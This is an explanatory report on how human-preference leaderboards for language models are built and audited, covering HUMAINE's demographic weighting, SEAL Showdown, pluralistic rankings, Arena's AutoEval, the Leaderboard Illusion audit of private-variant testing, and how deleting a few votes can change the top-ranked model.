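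Pooling people who share a trait gives far more votes per ranking. HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by the participant-recruitment company Prolific, is the most thorough attempt at this so far. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and paid them £9 an hour to compare 28 models.

The study recruited roughly equal numbers of people for each of 22 groups across the US and Britain. Each country had three age groups (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over) and four ethnic groups. The US also had three political groups, and Britain had five. People who qualified for several groups could take part once for each. An algorithm favoured pairs of models for which the winner was hardest to predict.

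Participants chose their own topic and typed into a single box that sent the same message to both anonymous models. They had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same text repeatedly, and Prolific removed those with three warnings, who made up less than 1.6% of the sample. Each participant then named an overall winner and judged the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety. Participants could choose a tie for any of the five judgments.

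The statistical model extends Bradley-Terry in two ways. It gives ties their own probability, and it lets each model's score depend on the voter's age group, ethnic group and politics. If θ is a model's baseline score and u is the sum of its three adjustments for a particular voter, A's advantage over B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3,

and the three outcomes have probabilities

P(A wins) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η)/Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν.

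The number ν measures how readily people call a tie. When two models are equal, people call a tie 10% of the time if ν = 0.22 and 65% of the time if ν = 3.7.

A group with about 2,000 comparisons has only around 140 per model. If each group were fitted separately, a model's score in that group would have an interval of nearly ±60 points on Arena's scale. Petrova and colleagues therefore use partial pooling, which fits all the groups together and pulls each group's adjustments towards zero, more strongly when the data show little variation between groups. Their statistical model also initially assumes that the differences are small, with a typical adjustment of around 15 points, so it estimates a large difference between age groups only if the votes consistently support one.

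In the last step, post-stratification, Petrova and colleagues average a model's adjustments for each trait, weighted by the groups' population shares, and add the result to its baseline score. They describe the shares as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political shares must come from another source. Averaging scores differs slightly from averaging win rates, as the two-group example did, but at gaps of that size both methods put A about 28 points behind.

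### How far age, ethnicity and politics moved the rankings

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall among the 28 models, ahead of DeepSeek's V3, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. The ranking orders models by their expected points against all the others, with half a point for a tie, a form of Borda count.

Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and ranked first among them in both countries.

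Some of this movement must be chance, and the paper gives no figure for how far ranks would move if all groups had the same tastes. But the groups were similar in size, so chance alone is unlikely to move ranks twice as far for age as for ethnicity. It is less clear how much the movement matters, because Petrova and colleagues found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable, and when models are that close, a few points can move one several places.

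The age groups may also have ranked the models differently because they asked about different things. Participants chose their own topics, and the published comparison of age groups doesn't control for topic. If younger people more often wanted help with creative writing and older people more often asked about their health, their rankings could differ even if they agreed on the answers to any given question. A developer deciding what to fix needs to know whether the difference comes from the questions or from the voters' preferences. This hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot for older customers, since those customers will bring their own questions.

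The model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it has no separate term for, say, older Republicans. Petrova and colleagues used tie rates to test this simplification. Combinations of traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups, depending on the country and the pair of traits. The largest departure from a simple sum was two percentage points in the US and 8.5 in Britain, but some of the British groups were very small. Black supporters of Reform UK supplied 26 observations, so a tie rate near 10% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Two groups can call ties equally often and still prefer opposite models, so this test is weak evidence about whether the effects on rankings also add up.

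The ranking also changed with the question voters were asked. xAI's Grok-3 ranked second for task performance and eighth for communication style. Magistral ranked second for fluidity and 12th for trust and safety, though 65% of judgments in that last category were ties, perhaps because an ordinary chat about cooking or football gives a model little chance to be unsafe. Only 10% of the overall verdicts were ties, and the share rose with voters' age, from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest.

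HUMAINE and Arena differ in more than their voters, so HUMAINE's results don't show how Arena's ranking would look with a representative crowd. An AI classifier labeled 71.5% of HUMAINE's conversations as information seeking and 2.4% as technical assistance, while a quarter of Arena's prompts in mid-2025 were about coding. Post-stratification also makes HUMAINE's sample representative only in the traits it adjusts for, and Petrova and colleagues list gender, education and income among the traits they left out. People who take paid studies online may also differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

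### SEAL Showdown and votes inside ordinary chats

Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data to AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. The voters are contributors to Outlier, its data-work platform. They get free use of leading models in a chat app and are sometimes asked to compare two answers, which they can decline to do. A Scale product manager told Bloomberg (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025) that contributors are not paid to vote and regard the free access as a perk. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), the company promises "representative rankings from a global user base" and says it can verify each user's country, education, profession, language and age.

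The users are global, with 32% in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. They are also young, with a median age of 31 and only 7.4% aged 55 or over. Scale AI reports that 88.6% have a college degree and that more than half have an advanced or professional one, but the first figure includes current students, and the second includes anyone with a bachelor's degree who works in a professional field. Scale publishes tables for separate groups, but its method does not weight voters to match a population.

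While a user is chatting with a model of their choice, the app offers to show that model's next answer beside one from another model, with both names hidden. Users can skip the comparison only before seeing the answers, so they can't drop out after finding the choice difficult. The winning answer stays in the conversation, and the app suggests switching to the model that wrote it. About 60% of participants have taken part in three comparisons or fewer, and users with fewer than 20 account for 95.3% of the total.

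One of the two models has always written the earlier turns, which gives it an advantage. Scale's regression controls for this, as well as for side of the screen, length, formatting and loading time. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale suspects that they take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. That adjustment is right only if users were rewarding the wait itself, rather than better answers produced by the extra thinking.

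In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without the controls and fourth with them. By November, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, an analysis of GPT-5's results, it was still joint first without controls but 12th with them. That is a much larger change in rank than any Petrova and colleagues report between age groups.

### Do Showdown's groups disagree?

When Showdown launched, Gu reported that ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude for first on every other continent, with Gemini also tied for first in Africa and Oceania. Sample size explains most of these differences, rather than regional taste. Showdown ranks a model first unless another model's whole interval lies above its own, so more models share first place where there are fewer votes and the intervals are wider.

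In the overall table of 20 September 2025, the best ChatGPT model led the best Gemini model by 53 points. If users everywhere had exactly these preferences, and each continent cast votes in proportion to its number of users, the intervals would widen as follows.

| Continent | Share of users | Gemini ties with ChatGPT if the gap is below |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 32.3% | 28 points |
| North America | 25.0% | 31 points |
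| Europe | 20.4% | 35 points |
| South America | 11.6% | 46 points |
| Africa | 8.6% | 54 points |
| Oceania | 2.1% | 108 points |

If the gap were 53 points on every continent, Gemini would tie for first only in Africa and Oceania, as Gu reported. By the same calculation, Claude and ChatGPT would tie on every continent, but they did not tie in Europe. ChatGPT's lead over Claude there must have been more than about 36 points, compared with 19 overall, and chance could easily produce that difference.

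The results by age have a little more support. Gu found ChatGPT ahead among users aged 30 to 50, Claude and ChatGPT tied among younger users, and all three companies tied among those over 50. The over-50s are also a small group, so the three-way tie alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with HUMAINE, where Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with older people. Scale AI could publish score differences with intervals for each group, which would be far more informative than ranks. Small groups remain a problem even as the site grows. In a table from March 2026, Scale listed between 7,423 and 23,844 votes per model, so a group that casts 2% of the votes supplies only about 150 to 480 for each.

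Showdown's order differs from Arena's. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) simulated an overall Bradley-Terry ranking from Arena's July 2025 votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both in that ranking and in Showdown's ranking without controls. OpenAI's o3 was fourth in the simulated ranking but ninth in Showdown's, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was eighth in the simulated ranking and fifth in Showdown's. The voters may be the reason, but Showdown also has half Arena's share of coding prompts (12.4%), and o3 often returned plain text in Showdown, whose users like formatting.

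When GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, Scale AI tested one other possible explanation, that people in the middle of a chat want a quick reply. In November 2025 the default version of GPT-5 ranked 19th of 22 entries, and it did worse the more it was set to think. Scale AI asked separate annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models. GPT-5 lost most of its decisive comparisons with 11 of them, and won only 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The samples were small, at 55 to 84 comparisons per opponent, but the losses were too heavy and consistent to be chance. Impatience in the middle of a chat is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test doesn't show whether a different population would have rated GPT-5 higher.

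Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, and Scale sells them data from the same kind of contributors who vote on Showdown. Prolific's business is recruiting paid participants for other organisations' studies. Scale and Prolific therefore gain if customers believe that an anonymous crowd isn't good enough. Prolific has published HUMAINE's data, so others can check whether the age differences hold up. Scale doesn't share the votes behind its rankings, to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't check the group differences it reports.

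### A list for people who disagree

Post-stratification weights each group by its share of the population, but the result is still an average. If 60% of a population likes one kind of model and 40% likes the opposite kind, a correctly weighted ranking can fill all the top places with the majority's favourites. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking that avoids this.

Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. The model earlier in the alphabet then wins every pairing by 60 to 40, and a Bradley-Terry fit puts them in alphabetical order. The top three are therefore a, b and c, the three that 40% of users like least. A second population has more varied tastes but exactly the same 60 to 40 result in every pairing, so the ranking is the same. In that population, every user's favourite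 is among the top three.

No analysis of the pairwise totals can distinguish these two populations. To see whether the people who reject a are the same ones who reject b and c, researchers need several votes linked to each person.

The fairness condition is called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which exceeds the one-third limit for a top three, so the list fails. Replacing c with f makes the list stable, because nobody then prefers an outside model to all three. A ranking is stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all meet the condition.

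Their algorithm builds a list in rounds. Each round picks a few models that suit a large share of the remaining users, then sets aside the users who are now well served. To make a ranking, the algorithm computes lists of one, two, four, eight models and so on, and joins them, leaving out repeats. A simpler variant adds one model at a time.

The mathematical guarantee is loose. For a single list of k models, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the share of users who prefer any one outside model is at most about 16/k. This bound exceeds 100% for any list shorter than 16, so it is uninformative for a top ten. For the full ranking, the bound is about 64/k. The evidence for the method therefore comes from simulations, in which it did much better than the guarantee.

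The main simulation used the 20 highest-ranked models from Arena's July 2025 votes. Those votes don't include voter traits, so Haghtalab and colleagues treated the 20 largest prompt categories as groups of users and gave each group's simulated users rankings that varied around the category's ranking. With little variation, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both failed the condition. With moderate variation, only the top five failed, and with a lot of variation, nothing failed. Both versions of the new method passed every time.

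The failures are less alarming than they sound, because the simulated users left out of the top five apparently preferred an earlier version of the model in first place and would have lost little by using the newer one. The Bradley-Terry top five were Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT-4o, Grok-3, o3 and DeepSeek R1. Google's March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came sixth overall but was the top model in two categories, which together held 30% of the simulated users. That share exceeds the limits for a top four (25%) and a top five (20%), where the ranking failed, but not the limit for a top three (33%), where it did not.

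Prompt categories also don't represent groups of people well. One person may ask for both code and poems, so separate groups of "coders" and "poets" may contain the same users. The method could be more useful on data like HUMAINE's, where the groups are real, but it needs many votes from each person. In sample runs on the Arena simulation, the main algorithm collected a median of 24 comparisons per user from 39,080 users, and the simpler variant collected a median of five, and up to 45, from 74,150 users. In the 2023 Arena data, fewer than 1% of users had voted in 25 battles.

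Unlike the portfolio of rankings that Moondra and colleagues proposed, this approach keeps a single public list, so readers don't have to know which group they belong to. But a high rank no longer means that most people prefer the model to those below it. In the 60–40 example, f moves into the top three even though it loses to every other model.

### Predicting the same crowd

Arena has also begun to rank models without waiting for voters. Its AutoEval system went live on 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). It uses a reward model, an AI system trained on millions of Arena votes to score answers as voters would. When a new model comes out, AutoEval has it answer prompts from recent battles and predicts how voters would compare its answers with those other models gave. It then combines these predicted votes with the human votes for the other models to produce a score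 in under an hour.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and predicted scores for models released afterwards. The predicted order had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the order from later human votes. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart, and always when the gap was over 15 points.

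These results are impressive, and the test on later models was demanding. But the votes used to train and test the system came from the same site. If Arena's voters are younger than the public, or more impressed by long answers, a reward model that predicts their votes perfectly will reproduce those tendencies, and its correlation with their votes will be just as high. Comparing AutoEval with the choices of a recruited panel such as HUMAINE's would show how well its predictions hold for other people.

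AutoEval makes the prompt mix easier to change. Arena chooses which prompts the reward model judges, so it can rank models on a hospital's or a law firm's questions without waiting for doctors or lawyers to visit. It can't produce a ranking for a particular group of voters this way, because the votes used to train the reward model don't record who cast them.

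## Audits of sampling and private testing

Visitors decide who wins each battle, but Arena sets how often each model appears and when to retire it. Developers choose how many unreleased versions, called private variants, to test under anonymous labels before a launch. The published votes reveal little about these choices, partly because Arena leaves out battles with private variants. The fullest outside account is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit that Singh, Nan and colleagues released in April 2025 and presented that December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

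Singh and colleagues criticise uneven sampling, silent retirement and private testing as parts of one unfair system. But some of these practices can push a score in one direction, while others only make it less certain or give a developer more prompts to learn from.

### Where the evidence comes from

The audit draws on about two million battles and covers 243 public models from 42 developers. Most of the battles come from records Arena had published. Arena supplied another 43,729 under a policy that let developers request a fifth of the data on their own models. Singh and colleagues also collected leaderboard snapshots from January 2024 to April 2025 and used the growth in vote counts to see which models were still active.

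None of these records include private variants. To find them, the auditors ran a script that entered 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. It asked both models who they were, followed up with an easy question such as whether the Earth is round, and voted for a tie. Arena discards such battles, so these votes should not have affected any score.

A model's answer about its own origin is fair but not conclusive evidence. Several experimental routers that Arena itself was testing called themselves ChatGPT, presumably because they had passed the question to an OpenAI model. The auditors could not identify 14 private models. Their three-month audit also covered Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so Meta may have been testing more than usual and other developers less.

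Several of the auditors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and the others come from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) quotes the audit's account of how it began. Cohere staff noticed that Aya Expanse, one of their open-weight models (which anyone can download), seemed to get few battles. They asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at once. As a competitor with a complaint, Cohere has a motive to read the evidence harshly, but it could also do things that a neutral outsider could not, such as entering test models and examining the prompts they received.

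### How often each model appears

A model's sampling rate is the share of battles in which it appears. Each battle has two models, so if 60 models appeared equally often, each would have a rate of 3.3%. Singh and colleagues used the script's log to find, for each developer, the highest rate that any of its models reached on a single day, counting only days with at least 100 battles.

| Developer | Model | Battles that day | Sampling rate |
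|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (private) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (private) | 18 of 165 | 10.9% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

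These samples are small, so 5 battles out of 151 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%, and 34 out of 100 with a rate from 25% to 44%, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference. Using the busiest day exaggerates the difference, because a developer with many models has more chances to record an unusually high figure, and because Arena gave new models extra battles. GPT-4.5 reached 34% on 28 February, the day after the date in its name. Newness doesn't fully explain the difference, though, since Reka's model was also unreleased and never came close to enigma's rate.

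A high sampling rate mainly makes a model's score more precise. The model collects votes faster, so its confidence interval narrows sooner, but it doesn't win a larger share of its battles. Uneven sampling can shift scores when the prompt mix changes over time, or when the Bradley-Terry formula fits poorly and the battles are not reweighted, but neither effect consistently favours the model with more battles. Cohere could fairly complain that its models received fewer prompts and took longer to get a reliable score, but the sampling rates alone don't show that their scores were too low.

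LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site gives the best models more battles, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. This policy is reasonable for a site that depends on volunteers, who come partly to try the best models, but it means Arena did not choose battles purely to make the ranking as accurate as possible.

Singh and colleagues recommend a rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2024. The chance of drawing a pair of models would be proportional to

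√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes on the pair so far and V measures how much its results vary. The expression is the amount by which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty in the pair's win rate. If two pairs are equally variable, one with 100 votes gets about 31 times as many new battles as one with 1,000. The auditors saw no evidence that the live site used this rule. It would not have ended the peaks at launch, because new models have the fewest votes, but it would have stopped models from getting extra battles just for ranking high.

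### Models that disappear

Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer. Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues describe the 205 as silently retired, in addition to the 47, but the two groups must overlap because they add up to 252. At least 158 models had therefore almost stopped appearing without being listed as retired.

Arena has to retire some models. If all 243 had shared the battles equally, each would have appeared in only 0.8% of them, and new models would have waited a long time for a usable score. The audit's criticism of how Arena chose and announced retirements is stronger. Under the published rule, Arena could retire a model with 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three developers offered a strictly better model at the same price or less. The rule didn't make clear whether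 a model had to meet one condition or both. Price was also an odd criterion, since many models ran on the site for free and prices elsewhere vary by host.

About 88% of open models were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. This modest gap may partly reflect age and strength, since it makes sense to retire weak or outdated models. Singh and colleagues propose retiring the lowest 30% within each of three groups (proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source) once the scores have settled. That would keep all three groups in the comparison, but Arena might have to retire a strong proprietary model while keeping a weaker open one.

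A retired model receives no new votes. If voters keep asking the same kinds of question, its confidence interval just stops narrowing. If the questions change, retirement can bias its score and those of other models, as the audit's four-model simulation showed. The developer also stops receiving new prompts through the retired model.

### Who receives the prompts

Each battle sends the user's prompt to two models, so three million votes represent about six million requests. By the audit's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of these requests and Google 19.2%. If OpenAI's models rarely faced each other, the company received prompts from as many as 41% of all battles. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of requests, about 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

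LMArena disputed the audit's figure for open-source models, which it said was 8.8% of the leaderboard in the first version. LMArena's own statistics put open models at 40.9%. The figures differ largely because the 8.8% excluded open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, whose licences carry restrictions. In the NeurIPS version, 83 open-weight models account for 29.7% of the data. Singh and colleagues' conference slides give proprietary developers 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for open models of both kinds, close to LMArena's figure.

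A developer's share of prompts depends on who hosts its models and how many variants it enters, as well as on the models' popularity. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it. When another firm hosted the model, the developer had to rely on public releases or ask Arena for a fifth of the records. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant in the draw to 19.4% with three.

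The number of private variants doesn't reliably show how much data a company gets from them. In the auditors' text and vision samples, responses from Meta's 43 private variants identified the models 844 times. Responses from Google's ten variants did so 985 times, because Arena sampled several of them heavily.

Receiving more prompts affects a model's score only if the developer uses them to train or select models. The score then rises because the model has become better at answering what Arena's visitors ask, which may not help a buyer whose users ask about other things.

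### Private variants before a launch

On the main text leaderboard, the auditors found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Cohere entered four for the audit's own experiments. No other outside developer had more than four, and academic laboratories had none.

Private testing can bias scores through best-of-N selection. Every measured score depends partly on luck in which votes come in. A developer that tests N variants and releases the one with the highest score will, on average, pick one whose score was raised by luck. Singh and colleagues prove that the expected highest of several scores exceeds the expected value of any one of them whenever the scores vary at all.

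The size of this effect depends on the number of votes. In an evenly matched battle, each vote contributes a fixed amount of information, and the standard error of a score after n votes is 347/√n points. At 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 13 points too high. The same calculation gives the expected gain for other cases:

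| Votes per variant | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Meta's variants may not all have reached 3,000 votes. Arena had collected about three million votes in two years, or about 4,100 a day, so the script's 150 daily battles were about one for every 27 votes. Meta's most frequent private variant appeared 73 times in the script's battles and the median one 23 times, which suggests about 2,000 and 600 votes respectively. Seven of the 27 variants appeared only 18 times in total. These estimates are rough, and testing may have continued after the script stopped. Fewer votes make each score noisier but also leave fewer variants with scores worth comparing. Choosing among ten variants with 1,000 votes each would add about 17 points.

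### The dispute over the simulation

The first version of the audit included a simulated gain of about 100 points, which Arena's organisers rejected. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread and never fitted the Bradley-Terry model. They ran their own simulation using real Arena votes and reported a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each.

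Singh and colleagues later derived a formula for identical variants, which gives 17.7 points in the same case. The formula is an approximation that overestimates the gain unless the number of variants is very large, and the exact expected gain is 14.3 points. Ties add less variance to a score than wins and losses do, so they could account for most of the remaining difference from Arena's figure. If 35% of battles are ties, the standard error falls from 6.3 points to 5.1, and the expected gain falls to between 11 and 12. Arena's figure for identical variants is therefore about right.

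In the revised simulation, which generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, 20 variants yield a gain of about 50 points. A gain that large requires the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times what luck alone produces at 3,000 votes. Most of the gain therefore comes from assuming that the variants truly differ, and Arena's complaint that the spread is arbitrary still applies. The auditors had no access to the scores of Meta's variants and could not measure the real spread.

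Arena also argues that selection luck vanishes because each released model keeps collecting fresh votes. This is correct, but it takes time if the old votes stay in the fit. Arena used to publish a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. At that point, the score of the best of 27 identical variants would be about 16 points too high. After another 2,000 votes, the average error would halve to about eight points, which could still change the order at the top of the table. Reducing it to one point would take about 29,000 further votes.

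### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that works with images, in Arena without disclosing that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with intervals of about ±20 points. Four other models scored between them.

Arena replied that the intervals overlap and the gap is statistical noise. The arithmetic supports this, because the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. The four models in between also make the gap look more important than it was, since Arena's ranks allowed for overlapping intervals. LMArena said the first version of the audit omitted these intervals, but the revision includes them.

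Singh and colleagues are also right that a developer could exploit such noise. A developer that kept the 1069 and discarded the 1052 would have a score 8.5 points above the average of the two, even though its model was no better. On average, choosing the higher of two scores this uncertain adds about six points. The trial illustrates the mechanism well, but a single pair of scores can't show how often developers benefit from it or by how much.

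A second trial compared two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Identical models would differ by at least 38 points only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. If so, Cohere learned from Arena about a difference that its own tests had not clearly revealed.

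### When the variants really differ

Real variants differ in their training data, settings and final tuning. Suppose a developer has 27 variants whose true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The highest measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant's true score. About 38 of those points come from the top variant's greater strength on Arena, and about four come from luck. Luck adds less than the 13 points it adds with identical variants because true strength now helps determine which variant comes first.

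Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as selection bias and stress that it persists however many votes are collected. Arena says the real part of the gain "is not a problem", because *Feedback on Figure 7* treats helping developers find their best model as part of a benchmark's job. Arena has the better argument on the narrow question of whether the score is accurate for the released model, since a score that is 38 points higher is not inflated if voters do prefer the chosen variant by that much.

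But the developer chose the variant because it pleased Arena's voters, and some of what pleases them may be of little use to anyone else. If half the true variation comes from general quality and half from features that only Arena's voters like, about 19 of the 38 points will carry over to other users. Collecting fresh votes corrects for luck, but it would leave the other 19 points in the ranking because they come from choosing a variant that suits Arena's voters.

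Extra attempts also affect comparisons between companies. In another of the audit's simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger rival by testing several models and submitting the best, while the rival submits only one. The ranking then orders the two released models correctly but is misleading about which company generally builds better ones. However, the simulated rival is unusually passive, since a real company would use internal tests to choose among its own candidates and capture some of the same gain.

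Singh and colleagues cite quick changes at the top of the leaderboard as further evidence of parallel testing. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. It seems unlikely that Google built a new model in a week, but it might have had two close to completion. The dates also don't show how many variants each company tried.

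### Was the policy secret?

The auditors call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few developers. LMArena replies that the rules had been public since the site's organisers published a policy on 1 March 2024, a date LMSYS (2024) also gives. Willison (2024) quoted the policy's central passage that April, and it allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, so the existence of private testing was public knowledge.

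The quoted passage doesn't mention testing many variants at once. In its reply to the audit, Arena promised to "explicitly state" in a future version that developers could do this, which suggests that the existing policy had not made it clear. Although the option was open to every developer, those that knew about it had an advantage. Cohere had entered models since March 2024 but had never entered a private variant until the audit's experiments.

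Arena denied favouring large laboratories and said they submit more models because they develop more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens any claim that Arena shut Cohere out, but the comparison omits Meta, which had 43 variants, and some of Cohere's tests were part of the audit itself.

The organisers also said they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, to stop companies from reporting the highest score they got in testing. This prevents a company from advertising one variant's score while releasing another, but the company can still test 27 variants, release the one that scored highest and leave the other 26 scores unpublished. Willison was disappointed that Arena didn't address this in its first answers. He asked for a note beside each top model showing how many variants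 its developer had tested and how they scored.

Singh and colleagues kept their main findings when they presented the work at NeurIPS, but the conference abstract no longer names Meta as the company behind the 27 variants. It also says that the audit's largest reported training gain was on ArenaHard, a separate set of prompts with an AI judge. The earlier wording had suggested that the gain applied to Arena itself, a claim to which Arena had objected.

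### What Arena changed

Arena has revised its policy several times since the audit. LMArena's revision of 8 September 2025 was the first to address several of the complaints directly, and the version in force in October 2026 goes further on sampling.

| | Early 2025 | September 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of public models | More battles for new and top-ten models | Rises with a model's score and its uncertainty | Typically uniform, with adjustments |
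| Several private variants | Allowed in practice | Explicitly allowed | Explicitly allowed |
| Scores based on pre-release votes | Published after 2,000 votes in total | Preliminary until enough fresh votes | Preliminary until enough fresh votes |
| Retired models | 47 listed, at least 158 others inactive | Public list | Public list |

The September 2025 policy still gave high-scoring models more battles. By 30 April 2026, Arena described sampling as typically uniform, but the current policy allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", which could cover almost anything. Without published sampling rates or another audit like the one in 2025, it is unclear how close to uniform the sampling is.

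All three recent versions require at least one public model in every battle and two public models in at least 20% of battles. Private variants could therefore take part in up to 80% of battles and fill up to 40% of all places in battles. Near-uniform sampling applies only to public models, so heavy private testing can still leave every public model with fewer votes.

Arena introduced a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025 to warn readers about selection luck. It had planned to apply the label only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The adopted rule is better because it covers every model that went through anonymous testing, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove the label. The policy also lets Arena list a model once its score is stable, after as few as 1,000 votes. At 1,000 votes, the top score among 27 identical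 variants would be about 22 points too high.

Since 2026, developers have also been able to launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before releasing it elsewhere, provided they confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. This rule addresses the problem with Meta's customised Maverick, which was not the version Meta released to the public. It does not limit how many other variants a developer can try first.

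Arena has not adopted the audit's main proposals on private testing. Cohere's summary of the audit suggested limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time and keeping every submitted model's score public. If each variant received 3,000 votes, a limit of three would cut the 13-point gain from luck to about five points, provided developers could not test one batch after another. The current policy limits variants only by the site's capacity and doesn't require developers to disclose how many they tested. Developers can still withdraw a private variant during testing, but Arena will not stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

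Arena could remove the luck without limiting private testing by scoring each released model only on votes cast after its release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four other leaderboards, including code and search, from votes cast on or after 1 July. Arena gave no reason for the change and has not made it a general rule.

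## Experiments that change the votes, the entrants or the training data

Auditors have to infer what Arena did from incomplete records. Researchers who have a published set of votes can instead alter one thing, refit the scores and see how much the ranking changes.

### Deleting a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, they needed to remove only two for one preview version of GPT-4 to replace another in first place. Other sets of human votes needed more:

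| Votes | Total | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Arena, vision | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Trying every pair of deletions on the text votes would mean refitting the scores 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues fit them once and estimate each vote's influence from how the scores start to change as that vote's weight falls. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, deleting one battle changes a model's score by roughly

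(p − y) / Σ p_k(1 − p_k),

where p is the model's predicted chance of winning that battle, y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, and the sum runs over all its battles. The result is in log-odds, and multiplying by 174 converts it to Elo points. Huang and colleagues then delete the votes that do most to keep the leader in front and refit the scores exactly. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but a smaller set of votes might also work, because the estimate can miss votes that matter only in combination.

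Upsets matter so much because they have a larger effect in the numerator. Both deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to far weaker models, one on a question about Python packages and the other on C++ projects for a student's CV. If the fit gave GPT-4 a 95% chance of winning, deleting the loss has an effect of 0.95 in the numerator, 19 times the 0.05 effect of deleting an expected win.

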